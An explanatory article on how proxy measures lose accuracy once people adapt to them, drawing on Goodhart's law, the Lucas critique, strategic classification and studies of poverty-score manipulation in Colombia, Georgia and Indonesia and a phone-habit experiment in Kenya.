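# Proxy categories that stop working once people adapt to them

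## What a proxy category is and how adaptation breaks it

A proxy is an observable sign that an institution uses in place of a category it wants to identify but cannot observe, called the target category. A bank wants to stop fraudsters but sees only payments, so it blocks payments that look odd. An army looking for combatants watches for people who carry weapons. A welfare office that wants to reach poor households scores households' answers to a questionnaire. The target categories here are fraudsters, combatants and poor households, and the proxies are odd payments, weapons and low scores.

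Institutions rely on proxies because they usually have to decide before anyone knows who belongs to the target category. They may find out later, when a cardholder disputes a payment or an inspector visits a household. Evidence of membership that does not depend on the proxy is called ground truth. It tends to be slow and expensive to collect, and for some proxies nobody collects it at all.

A proxy can be accurate when a rule takes effect and lose its accuracy afterwards, because the rule gives people a reason to change what they show. Adaptation is a change in what people do or show because a rule attaches consequences to it. Collapse is a large loss of a proxy's accuracy caused by adaptation. Economists have discussed the general pattern since the 1970s, mostly as Goodhart's law, and computer scientists now study it as "strategic classification".

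### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 100 belong to the target category. That share, 1%, is the base rate. When the rule starts, 80 of the 100 targets show the sign, and so do 198 of the other 9,900 people, so the rule flags 278 people.

Recall is the share of targets that get flagged, here 80%. The remaining 20 targets are misses. Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets, here 80 out of 278, or 29%. Most flagged people are therefore not targets, even though the sign is quite strong. The likelihood ratio measures that strength as how many times more common the sign is among targets than among everyone else. Here 80% of targets and 2% of everyone else show the sign, so the ratio is 40.

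Bayes' rule connects these quantities:

odds that a flagged person is a target = odds for anyone in the population × likelihood ratio

The odds that a random member of the population belongs to the category are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 40 gives odds of 40 to 99, or a precision of 29%, so even a strong sign produces mostly false alarms when the category is this rare.

Now suppose that people learn about the rule, and 60 of the 80 targets who show the sign drop it but remain targets. The rule flags the 20 who still show it and the same 198 non-targets, 218 people in all. Precision falls to 9%, recall to 20% and the likelihood ratio to 10. The institution now misses 80 targets instead of 20.

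To the institution, this can look like success. Flags have fallen by a fifth, so an official who treats them as a count of targets will report that the problem is shrinking, even though the number of targets hasn't changed. The share of people the rule classifies correctly has also barely changed, from 97.8% at launch to 97.2% now, but a rule that flagged nobody would score 99%.

### Two routes to collapse

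In the example, targets shed the sign. People have a reason to do this when a flag brings a penalty, such as a blocked payment or a closed account. When a flag brings a benefit, such as a cash transfer or a school place, non-targets have a reason to acquire the sign. Suppose that all 80 targets who show the sign keep it and another 594 non-targets acquire it, so that 792 of the 9,900 non-targets now show it. The table compares the results.

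| | People flagged | Precision | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 278 | 29% | 80% | 40 |
| 60 targets shed the sign | 218 | 9% | 20% | 10 |
| 594 non-targets acquire the sign | 872 | 9% | 80% | 10 |

Precision falls by the same amount whether non-targets acquire the sign or targets shed it. In the first case, flags triple and somebody will notice the extra work, but in the second the workload falls, so the problem is easier to miss.

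A proxy's precision falls only if targets drop the sign at a higher rate than non-targets. Had the 198 non-targets dropped it at the same rate as the targets, about 50 of them would still show it and precision would have stayed at 29%, although the rule would catch only 20 targets in 100. If only non-targets dropped the sign, the rule would improve. The effect of adaptation therefore depends largely on whether the sign is harder for one group to change than for the other, which the section on phone habits in Kenya discusses.

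### Goodhart and Lucas

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many began to target the stock of money instead. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regularity seen in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recounts this history in an encyclopedia entry, reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), and describes his remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

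The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits that wording to Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997. ("Target" there means a goal, not a target category.) Her wording drops Goodhart's qualification "tend to", which is worth keeping. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find mathematically that the effect depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. In their example of overoptimisation, where pushing the measure too far stops serving the goal, the gap has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large gaps are comparatively common.

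The British episode that supplied the original evidence for Goodhart's law fits the popular version of the law rather loosely. In a 1974 Bank of England paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Graham Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. For broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For narrow money, only two errors were that large. Hacche considered whether the equations had been wrong from the start, but thought a structural change more likely. A 1971 reform had removed ceilings on bank lending and ended the clearing banks' agreement on interest rates, after which the banks began to compete for large deposits. On this account, people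 did respond to a change in the rules, but the change was a banking reform rather than a target for the money stock.

Goodhart's better argument compared targeted measures of money with untargeted ones. The oil shock and the property boom of 1973–74 disturbed all the monetary relationships, yet in most countries the one that the central bank had chosen as its target seemed to break down worst. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, cites later work by Andersen that also found targeted and untargeted measures behaving differently across a range of developed economies. However, central banks chose their targets because those measures had unusually stable records, and some of that stability was presumably luck. A measure chosen for a lucky record can be expected to lose more of its stability than other measures, even if nobody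 adapts to it.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas supplied the theory that Goodhart's remark lacked. Governments at the time compared policies by estimating statistical models of the economy from past data and using them to predict each policy's effects. Lucas objected that the numbers in such a model summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect policy to be, so a new policy will change the numbers.

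One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of inflation to go together with low unemployment and high output. Lucas imagined sellers who see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises by more than they expected, they put part of the rise down to extra demand for what they sell, and they produce more. Simplified, the result for the whole economy is

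output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where k is a positive number. As long as average inflation is steady, expected inflation is a constant, and a statistician looking at the data will find that each extra point of inflation goes with k extra units of output. Suppose a government takes this as an offer and raises inflation permanently by two points. Sellers come to expect the two points, both terms in the bracket rise by two, and output returns to normal. The statistician had measured correctly. The relationship held only for as long as sellers' expectations stayed where they were, and the policy moved them.

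Lucas still thought that these models could forecast well over short periods, and that outsiders could hope to predict how people would respond to a policy if it followed a settled rule that everyone understood. Goodhart sees his law as slightly broader than Lucas's critique because it also covers the authorities, who want to be seen to meet the targets they set and may overlook manipulation that helps them claim success.

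### When people adapt

Neither economist said how large an incentive has to be before people respond. The Reserve Bank of Australia paper comes close. It argues that changing behaviour is costly, so people may not respond to a small policy change, though a series of small changes can together give them enough reason to. It adds that innovation can lower that cost.

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into a model of decisions about individuals. An institution publishes a classifier *f*, which scores each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) based on observable features *x*. Each person sees the classifier and can change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), choosing the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Anyone the classifier already accepts makes no change. Anyone it would reject switches to the lowest-cost features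 it would accept, but only if that cost is below 2, the difference between −1 and +1.

The number 2 is just a product of the scoring. In general, a person adapts when the gain from a different decision exceeds the manipulation cost, which is the cost of changing the proxy without changing category. A fraudster who would lose €500 if a payment were blocked will spend €100 to make the payment look ordinary, but not €600. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, express the same condition as a budget, where a person will spend up to the amount a favourable decision is worth to them. They add that highly motivated people may do more to get that decision than the historical data would suggest.

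Hardt and colleagues give examples of both ways a proxy can collapse. In the first, non-targets acquire the sign. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school might be tempted to use it in admissions. Parents could then fill an attic with unread books, and the manipulation cost would be the price of the books. In the second, targets shed the sign. Spammers want to remove the signs of spam from their messages, and most of the cost is lost business. A longer message works as well for them as a short one, but removing the link may make a message worthless.

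To test the approach, Hardt and colleagues took 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that adding words or capital letters is a tenth as hard for a spammer as removing links or phone numbers, though they call these figures rather arbitrary. A classifier designed with these assumptions beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little, and also when the assumed difficulties were somewhat wrong. The researchers computed the spammers' responses from the model and didn't observe real spammers, so the experiment shows how much accuracy is at stake if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do.

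*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that the standard model assumes people know the classifier exactly, and studies what happens when they have to estimate it from examples. The standard assumption is too strong for many real rules. A bank does not publish its fraud rules, for example, and a person who does not know which sign matters cannot easily judge whether changing it is worthwhile. Hardt and colleagues nevertheless doubt that secrecy protects a rule for long, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions they see.

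### What can be mistaken for collapse

Low precision alone is not evidence that a proxy has collapsed, because the proxy may always have been poor. On its first day, the rule in the worked example was wrong about seven in ten of the people it flagged. Institutions can discover this late if they test a sign on a sample in which half the cases are targets, like the Apontador reviews. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 40 has a precision of 98% in such a sample but 29% in a population where 1% are targets, even if nobody has changed their behaviour. A claim of collapse needs a measurement from the time of launch, taken on the population the rule applies to.

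Drift is any change over time in the data a rule is applied to, whether or not the rule caused it. Suppose the number of targets halves to 50 for unrelated reasons, and the sign stays as common as before within each group. Precision drops from 29% to 17%, while the likelihood ratio remains at 40. The ratio is therefore better to watch than precision, though outside events can shift it too. Lucas noted that some of the drift in economic models comes from new technology rather than from people adapting to policy. Goodhart's comparison between targeted and untargeted measures helps distinguish adaptation from an outside shock, which should disturb both measures.

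Improvement is the hardest case to separate from collapse. People improve when they respond to a rule by changing the underlying fact along with the sign, whereas gaming changes only the sign. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, explain the difference with a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicants have improved. If good engineers just like to contribute, the extra contributions are gaming. Before the rule existed, the company would have seen the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case, so it may not be able to tell from its records which to expect.

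Their formal definition compares the true outcome *Y*, here engineering skill, with and without people's responses to the rule *f*:

*I*(*f*) = average *Y* after people respond to *f* − average *Y* before

Miller and colleagues class a rule as encouraging improvement if *I*(*f*) is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. They prove that finding a rule with a positive *I*(*f*) is in general as hard as working out what causes what among the features and the outcome. Common sense is a weak guide to this. For example, they cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, though many would expect it to.

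People who adapt to a sign that does not cause the outcome can still improve the outcome instead of gaming the sign. Exam marks do not cause knowledge, yet for many pupils the easiest way to get better marks is to learn the subject. Whether people make an honest change or a cosmetic one depends on which is easier.

"Gaming" also sounds like an accusation, and usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system. If a customer stops making a legal kind of payment because the bank keeps blocking it, the customer has changed only the proxy. This meets the definition of gaming, even though the customer has done nothing wrong.

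Improvement and evasion can look the same in the flagged cases. Suppose that the 60 people in the worked example who dropped the sign had really stopped being targets because they gave up fraud. The rule would flag the 20 remaining visible targets and the same 198 others, giving 218 flags with a precision of 9%, exactly as under evasion. The only difference would be among the people the rule does not flag, who would include 20 targets instead of 80. An institution that investigates only its flagged cases therefore cannot tell whether it has deterred people or taught them to hide. To find out, it needs an audit sample, a random selection of flagged and unflagged cases whose true category it investigates. The sample has to be large because the category is so rare, as the section on detection shows.

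## A poverty score in Colombia

In the early 1990s the Colombian government set out to direct more of its social spending to the poor. Countries where many people work informally cannot check incomes against tax records, so Colombia, like many others, used a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from facts an interviewer can see or ask about. The Colombian system is known by its Spanish acronym, SISBEN. A low score brought benefits, so people who were not poor had a reason to get one. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found evidence that many did, and that local officials did much of the manipulation.

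### From answers to a score

The SISBEN formula turned the answers to about 24 questions into points under four headings: education, housing, household make-up and utilities. The points added up to a score between 0 for the poorest families and 100 for the least poor. In a web appendix to their article, Camacho and Conover list the points for every answer. For example, a dirt floor scored 0 points, a cement floor 3.7 and a polished wood floor 6.9. The table applies the list to a hypothetical urban family of two parents and two small children.

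| Heading | Answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Both parents finished primary school; the main earner is self-employed without social security | 6.44 |
| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, three basic appliances | 17.35 |
| Household make-up | Two working adults and two children in two rooms; income per head is 30% of the minimum wage | 5.65 |
| Utilities | Mains water, toilet connected to the sewer, rubbish collection | 17.36 |
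| Total | | 46.80 |

Urban families qualified for most programmes with a score of 47 or less, so this family would qualify. With a tiled floor instead of a cement one, it would score 48.97, which is too high to qualify.

Until 2002 the main benefit of a qualifying score was subsidised health insurance. After that, a low score also gave access to housing improvements, food for the elderly and educational subsidies, though health insurance remained the largest programme. Families near the cutoff were poor. In a 1993 national survey, adults whose families would have scored 47 had 4.8 years of schooling on average, and their income per head was about 15% of the minimum wage.

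The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the computer program that calculated the scores. Municipalities decided when to hold interviews, sent interviewers door to door in the poorer neighbourhoods and processed the answers.

### The step at 47

Camacho and Conover analysed records from interviews that municipalities conducted between 1994 and 2003, covering about 18 million people in urban areas, or roughly 40% of Colombia's population. In the early years, many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. Interviewing voters just before an election need not be dishonest, and in the 2011 journal version Camacho and Conover call it strategic, reserving the word "corrupt" for later behaviour.

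Some time after July 1997, municipal officials received the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the number of families had changed smoothly from one score to the next around 47. From 1998, many families scored 47 or just below, and far fewer scored just above. Camacho and Conover estimate that this drop was close to zero in every year from 1994 to 1997. Their estimate for 1998 is more than ten times the largest of those, and by 2001 the drop had nearly doubled.

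They then recalculated each score from the recorded answers. Most of the results matched the recorded scores and showed the same step, so in most places whoever lowered the scores had changed the answers rather than typing a lower total over the true one. The changes were cruder in a few municipalities. Some recorded thousands of families with a score of zero, and four recorded whole-number scores, all below 47, that the formula could not have produced.

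Someone who knows the formula can also work out one set of qualifying answers and reuse it. Camacho and Conover therefore looked for families whose points under all four headings matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They flagged the places and months where such matches were most common, which gave them about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the respondents in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. Some of the matches may be innocent, since poor neighbours often have similar houses and incomes, but that explanation is hard to believe for one municipality, which recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31, with the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person.

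Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Three million is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to household surveys. If everyone who should have qualified did, about one in four qualifying scores was false.

"False" here means that the score did not follow from the family's real circumstances. Nobody checked how poor the three million people were. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that lowering scores did some good if the formula had wrongly excluded families in need.

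### Other explanations

The arithmetic of the score does not explain the step at 47. Camacho and Conover counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the number leading to each score changes smoothly, with a peak around 50 and no sudden drop at 47.

A recession is a more plausible explanation, since Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2% in 1999, which probably made more families poor. Camacho and Conover tested this explanation with national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which covered similar facts but did not affect benefits. They applied the SISBEN formula to survey answers from the same kinds of neighbourhoods. The 1993 survey scores looked very similar to the 1994 SISBEN scores, but by 2003 the two were very different. Survey scores had tended to rise as the economy grew, while the most common SISBEN score had fallen, and only the SISBEN scores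 had a step at 47.

This resembles Goodhart's comparison between targeted and untargeted measures of money, but it is cleaner because the same formula produced both sets of scores and only one set determined who got benefits. The comparison is limited because each survey covered only 9,000 to 20,000 households, some of the later questions may have been worded differently, and there was no survey in 1999. But if a recession was still pushing families below 47 in SISBEN in 2003, that year's survey should have shown some sign of it.

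There is also little sign that municipalities became better at finding the poor or left their poorest areas until last. The mix of richer and poorer neighbourhoods they visited stayed roughly constant, and the municipalities that held interviews later were not poorer. Camacho and Conover also checked one municipality with a clear step against the 1993 population census, and found that the blocks interviewers visited after 1998 had been no worse off than those visited earlier. A recession or a change in who was interviewed would shift the whole range of scores downwards, rather than produce a step at exactly 47 in the year after officials learned the formula.

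### Adaptation by officials

Why would an official lower a stranger's score? Camacho and Conover's answer is votes. Colombian mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or a preferred successor, or stand for another office later. In a simplified form of their model, a politician chooses what share of the people above the cutoff to bring below it:

share lowered = *k* × *R* × *b* × (1 − *F*) / *c*

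Here *R* is what winning the election is worth to the politician, *b* is what a qualifying score is worth to a voter, *F* is the share of people who already qualify, *c* reflects how hard it is to cheat, and *k* is larger when elections are more competitive. The release of the formula lowered *c* because an official who wanted to help a family qualify no longer had to guess which answers mattered and by how much.

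The model predicts more cheating where elections are close. Camacho and Conover measured closeness by the winner's margin in the previous mayoral election, and compared it with the size of the step in the six months before the next election, when campaigning is legal. When closeness was one standard deviation higher, the step was about 0.18 standard deviations larger. They found no significant relationship in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. This pattern fits the model, but the main result rests on only 132 observations, and the difference between 0.18 and the estimate for a year earlier (0.07, with a standard error of 0.05) could be due to chance.

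The model also predicts less cheating where monitoring is stronger. In the web appendix, Camacho and Conover report that municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation had smaller steps. The steps were only 0.03 to 0.07 of a standard deviation smaller for each standard deviation increase in monitoring.

Officials can manipulate a poverty score even if its designer chose items that are hard for households to fake. Many of the SISBEN items were hard for a Colombian household to fake. A family could not easily claim a dirt floor while the interviewer was standing on tiles, and it had to show identity cards or birth certificates to prove who lived there. But at the data-entry stage, falsifying the answer about the floor takes no more effort than falsifying the answer about income, and officials can use the same false answers for thousands of families.

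It is less certain how much of the adaptation came from officials. The evidence against them is the timing, the repeated answers and newspaper reports of politicians trading SISBEN interviews for votes. But the 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers are only about one in seven of the estimated three million, and the records do not show who changed the rest. Households adapted too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families who hid their belongings or borrowed and lent children. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012) estimate that close to a fifth of the people with subsidised health insurance were ineligible and got it because their households answered strategically, and that better-off households gained more from this.

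In 2003 the government replaced the score with one based on a new questionnaire and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities.

### Households in Georgia

In Georgia, households themselves adapted to the score. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied a programme of cash payments that has used a proxy means test since 2015. The payments fall in steps as the score rises. A household whose score passes 57,000 or 60,000 loses 10 lari a month for each member. At 65,000 it loses 30 lari per member, or 120 lari (about $42) for a family of four. Households in the study had an average income of 288 lari a month.

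The welfare agency interviews households again when their circumstances change, and a household that thinks its score is wrong can request a new interview after a year. Scores from first interviews are distributed smoothly around all three cutoffs. Scores from the latest interviews are still smooth around 57,000 and 60,000, but they bunch just below 65,000. Only the requested interviews can explain this bunching. About 30% of households just above 65,000 requested one, compared with about 10% of those just below, while the agency's own repeat interviews were equally common on both sides. Three estimation methods all show that between 11% and 13% of the households just above the cutoff ended up below it.

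These results give a rough idea of how large an incentive has to be to prompt a request. Requests were free but took time, and a household could lose its benefits for at least a year if the interviewer judged its information unreliable. A family of four apparently found 120 lari a month worth the time and risk, but not 40 lari.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared households that had asked for a second interview to households that the agency had chosen to re-interview. Those that had asked were more likely to have stopped reporting livestock. There was no such difference for land or housing quality, which are harder to move or misreport. The agency's records do not show whether the animals were hidden or sold. Selling an animal would change what a family owns, not just the proxy, and might leave the family worse off in the long run.

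About half of the requests led to higher payments. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate the cost at about 109,000 lari a month, which is 25% of what the government had initially paid to households with first scores between 65,000 and 70,000, but a much smaller share of the whole programme. They call this a conservative lower bound, but it counts every successful request as manipulation, and some requests were surely honest. A family just above 65,000 has far more reason to contest a mistake than a family just below. The households that responded to the cutoff also tended to be poorer than others with similar scores, so the new scores may have been more accurate for some of them.

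### Televisions in Indonesia

Critics of proxy means tests worry that families will go without useful things, such as a phone or a cow, if owning them makes it harder to qualify. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested this with a nationwide experiment in Indonesia.

In 2015 the Indonesian government interviewed 25 million households to decide who should receive benefits. The researchers randomly varied the questionnaire between provinces. In about half of the 34 provinces, interviewers asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and in the rest, how many rooms it had. A second random split determined whether they asked about active SIM cards or modern toilets. Officials had explained at local meetings that the interviews would affect benefits, and most questions stay the same from one round to the next. So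 a family asked about a television could reasonably expect that owning one would count against it in future.

About six months later, a separate national survey of nearly 300,000 households covered all four items. In the provinces with the television question, households were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report a flat-screen television. About 11% of households reported one, so this was a fall of about 15%. Reports of rooms, toilets and SIM cards did not change.

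The households had changed what they reported, not what they owned. Banerjee and colleagues obtained monthly sales figures from a market research firm that covers 85–90% of the Indonesian market for large flat-screen televisions. For ownership to fall by 15% in six months, sales in the affected provinces would have had to fall by 61%. Sales did not fall, and the researchers could rule out a decline of more than about 4%. They conclude that at least 96% of the drop in reported televisions came from changes in reporting. A year later, even the difference in reports had disappeared. The phone companies' figures are too imprecise to show on their own whether SIM card ownership fell, but households did not report fewer SIM cards.

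Banerjee and colleagues suggest two reasons why people concealed televisions and not the other items. A television is easy to put under a cloth when an interviewer approaches, while rooms and toilets are in plain view. Denying a television would also help more. By their estimate, it would raise many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Households did not know the formula, but they may have guessed that a flat-screen television suggested wealth.

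This is strong evidence that adaptation can be small, at least where adapting means giving something up. It is weaker evidence about lying. The survey that recorded the missing televisions did not affect benefits, and the experiment could not measure how many people lied in the interviews that did. People had more at stake in those interviews, so a larger share may well have lied.

People misreported even in a survey that had no influence on benefits, and the Colombian study relied on surveys of that kind. Colombian families may have understated their possessions to survey interviewers too. If so, the survey scores were too low, and the gap between true scores and SISBEN scores was wider than Camacho and Conover found.

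The response in Indonesia may also have been small partly because the formula was secret and covered 34 housing characteristics and assets, so no single purchase was certain to make a family lose its benefits. Banerjee and colleagues contrast this with the window tax in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and Scotland, which used windows as a sign of wealth. Everyone knew the rule and could see how much tax each window added, and many owners boarded up their windows.

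## Phone habits as a sign of income: a field experiment in Kenya

The studies of poverty scores show that people change some signs more readily than others, but they don't measure the cost of each change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, estimated that cost for about 60 phone habits in an experiment in Nairobi and used the estimates to design rules that account for manipulation in advance.

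Björkegren and colleagues modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which lenders use software to decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones. They cite an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. Borrowers have a reason to find out which phone habits help them get a loan, and the researchers recount a 2015 news report of a fraudster who studied one lender's decisions for several months and then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people according to the income, or another characteristic, that their phone use suggested.

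### The three stages

The researchers recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones and installed an app on their phones. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures, including when people called and texted, which apps they used and how full the battery was. At enrolment, participants also reported their income and took a short intelligence test, and the researchers used these results as ground truth. Participants' own answers did not affect what the app later paid them, and a week of unusual phone use could not change those answers, so any response to the payments was gaming rather than improvement.

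Each participant began with a control week, which showed their natural habits because the payment was the same however they used the phone. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for one habit, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent after 6 p.m. A few offers deducted money instead. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to them.

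The final stage ran for eight weeks between November 2019 and January 2020. The app now offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. Some participants learned only this, while others also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders, which showed how much any combination of calls and texts would earn. The researchers also randomly varied the rule behind the payment. The standard rule was designed as if people would keep their usual habits, while the manipulation-aware rule allowed for the changes it would cause.

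### How far people shift

To build a manipulation-aware rule, the researchers needed to predict how people would respond to any rule they might choose. The simplest case is a rule that pays for one habit, such as the number of calls a person makes in a week:

payment = *α* + *βx*

Here *x* is the number of calls, *β* is the rule's weight, meaning the payment for each call, and *α* is a constant that everyone receives. A person who would naturally make *n* calls can make more or fewer, at a cost of

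½*c*(*x* − *n*)²

where *c* is larger for people who find it harder to change. With this quadratic cost, each extra call is harder than the one before. An extra call earns *β* and costs about *c*(*x* − *n*), so the person keeps adding calls until the two are equal:

*x* − *n* = *β*/*c*

The shift in behaviour is the rule's weight divided by the cost. The constant *α* doesn't affect it because people receive *α* whatever they do. In Hardt and colleagues' model, people either change enough to be accepted or do nothing, but here almost everybody changes their behaviour a little because every call pays. The single-habit offers let the researchers check the formula. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the amount on offer, although people seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards.

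### Equal and unequal shifts

Suppose an app should pay 100 shillings to each of two low earners, Ann and Ben, and 300 to each of two high earners, Carol and Dan. Ann and Ben naturally make 10 calls a week each, and Carol and Dan make 30 each. A rule that pays 10 shillings a call, with no fixed amount added, gets all four payments right until people change how much they call in response.

If *c* is 1 for everyone, each person makes 10 extra calls, earning 100 shillings for effort worth 50. The app now pays everyone 100 shillings too much. A constant of −100 corrects all four payments because it does not affect behaviour. The only loss is the wasted effort. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate a large population in which everyone has the same ability to shift, and find that the rule stays just as accurate however easy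 manipulation becomes.

Suppose that Ben and Dan have a *c* of 0.5, while Ann and Carol cannot change their habits. The average shift is still 10 calls, but Ben and Carol now both make 30, so no constant can separate them. With the constant of −100, the app pays each of the four 100 shillings too much or too little. The table also shows what happens if only the low earners or only the high earners can shift.

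| Calls per week | Ann (low) | Ben (low) | Carol (high) | Dan (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone adds 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Ben and Dan add 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Ann and Ben add 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Carol and Dan add 20 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

If only low earners can change their calling habits, calls stop being a sign of income, but if only high earners can, the gap between the groups widens and manipulation itself becomes a sign of high income. Björkegren and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation. The standard rule's squared error fell from about 25 to 20 when manipulation was easier for the people the rule was meant to favour than for others, but rose to 80 when it was harder for them.

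The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik study cases like Ben and Carol's in *Muddled Information* (2019). In older theories of signalling, people with more of the desired quality always find the sign easier to produce, so a stronger sign reliably indicates more of the quality. Frankel and Kartik show that the sign is no longer reliable when people also differ in how easily they can manipulate it and nobody can observe that difference. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight explain this result in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early version of their own paper. Someone who makes thirty calls may then be a high earner, or a low earner who is good at manipulation.

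A manipulation-aware rule limits the damage by giving people less reason to shift. If *y* is the right payment, a standard method chooses *α* and *β* to minimise the average of (*y* − *α* − *βn*)². The manipulation-aware method replaces each person's natural behaviour with the behaviour the rule would produce, and minimises the average of

[*y* − *α* − *β*(*n* + *β*/*c*)]²

When only Ben and Dan can add calls, the solution is a weight of about 6 shillings a call and a constant of about 44. Ben and Dan then each add 12 calls instead of 20. The app pays Ann 104 shillings, Ben 176, Carol 224 and Dan 296, so the errors are 76 shillings for Ben and Carol and only 4 for Ann and Dan. Using the method only requires knowing how widely the ability to manipulate varies, not who the manipulators are.

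This works only if the institution sticks to the lower weight. If the app treated the new numbers of calls as fixed and fitted a new rule to them, it would choose a weight of about 7.4, and Ben and Dan would shift further. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik distinguish institutions that can commit themselves, such as a government choosing whom to help, from competitive markets, where the rule ends up being whatever best fits the current data. They put lending in the second group. A digital lender might therefore find it hard to keep to a manipulation-aware rule even if it knew how to build one.

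### Cheap and costly habits

The table gives the estimated costs for six habits. The last column uses the formula to calculate how much a typical participant would change each habit if the app paid one cent each time.

| Habit | Estimated *c* (cents per action²) | Change per week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
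| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, probably because they cost less to send. People could also change outgoing calls more easily than incoming ones. Björkegren and colleagues conclude the same about communication in general, but there was hardly any difference for texts, possibly because people can ask their contacts for help. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The researchers left such side effects out of the manipulation-aware rules because they could not measure most of them precisely.

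Habits that are harder to describe, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, appeared far more costly to change than simple counts. But the estimation method pushes a cost upwards when the data show no clear response, so some of the highest figures may only mean that the researchers could not detect a change. For example, their estimate for the share of time a person spends within half a kilometre of the research centre is 184 billion. The low figures are also imprecise. In a direct comparison, an extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by 24.5 a week, with a standard error of 16.1. The evidence that people responded at all is much stronger, because in a joint test across the paid habits the probability of such results arising by chance was below 0.1%.

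People also differed in how easily they could change their habits. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill accounted for little of this difference. People who called their skills advanced shifted about 9% more than others, but that estimate is not robust. When the researchers repeated it many times with only one paid week per person, the results varied widely and their average had the opposite sign.

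People differed most in how much they changed the habits that were easy to change on average. This kind of variation makes Ben look like Carol in the example. A habit that is easy to change is therefore a poor basis for a rule, even if the institution can predict the average response exactly.

### Hiding and disclosing the rule

The standard rule for income paid a constant 301 shillings, plus 0.63 for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, minus 0.40 for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule paid slightly less for each call, 0.54, and cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.11. It also replaced the payment for texts received with a deduction of 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening. By the formula, the standard rule's deduction for texts sent would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer a week, and the smaller deduction would lead them to send 3 fewer.

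When participants saw the income rule, they made about 14 more calls a week and sent about 18 fewer texts, although both estimates are very uncertain. Those who knew only that the app was looking for high earners showed no clear response, and if anything changed their phone use in the wrong direction. Across all the rules in the final stage, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when participants knew the rule, compared with 38.5% when they did not. Most people evidently could not guess which phone habits a statistical model would link to high income.

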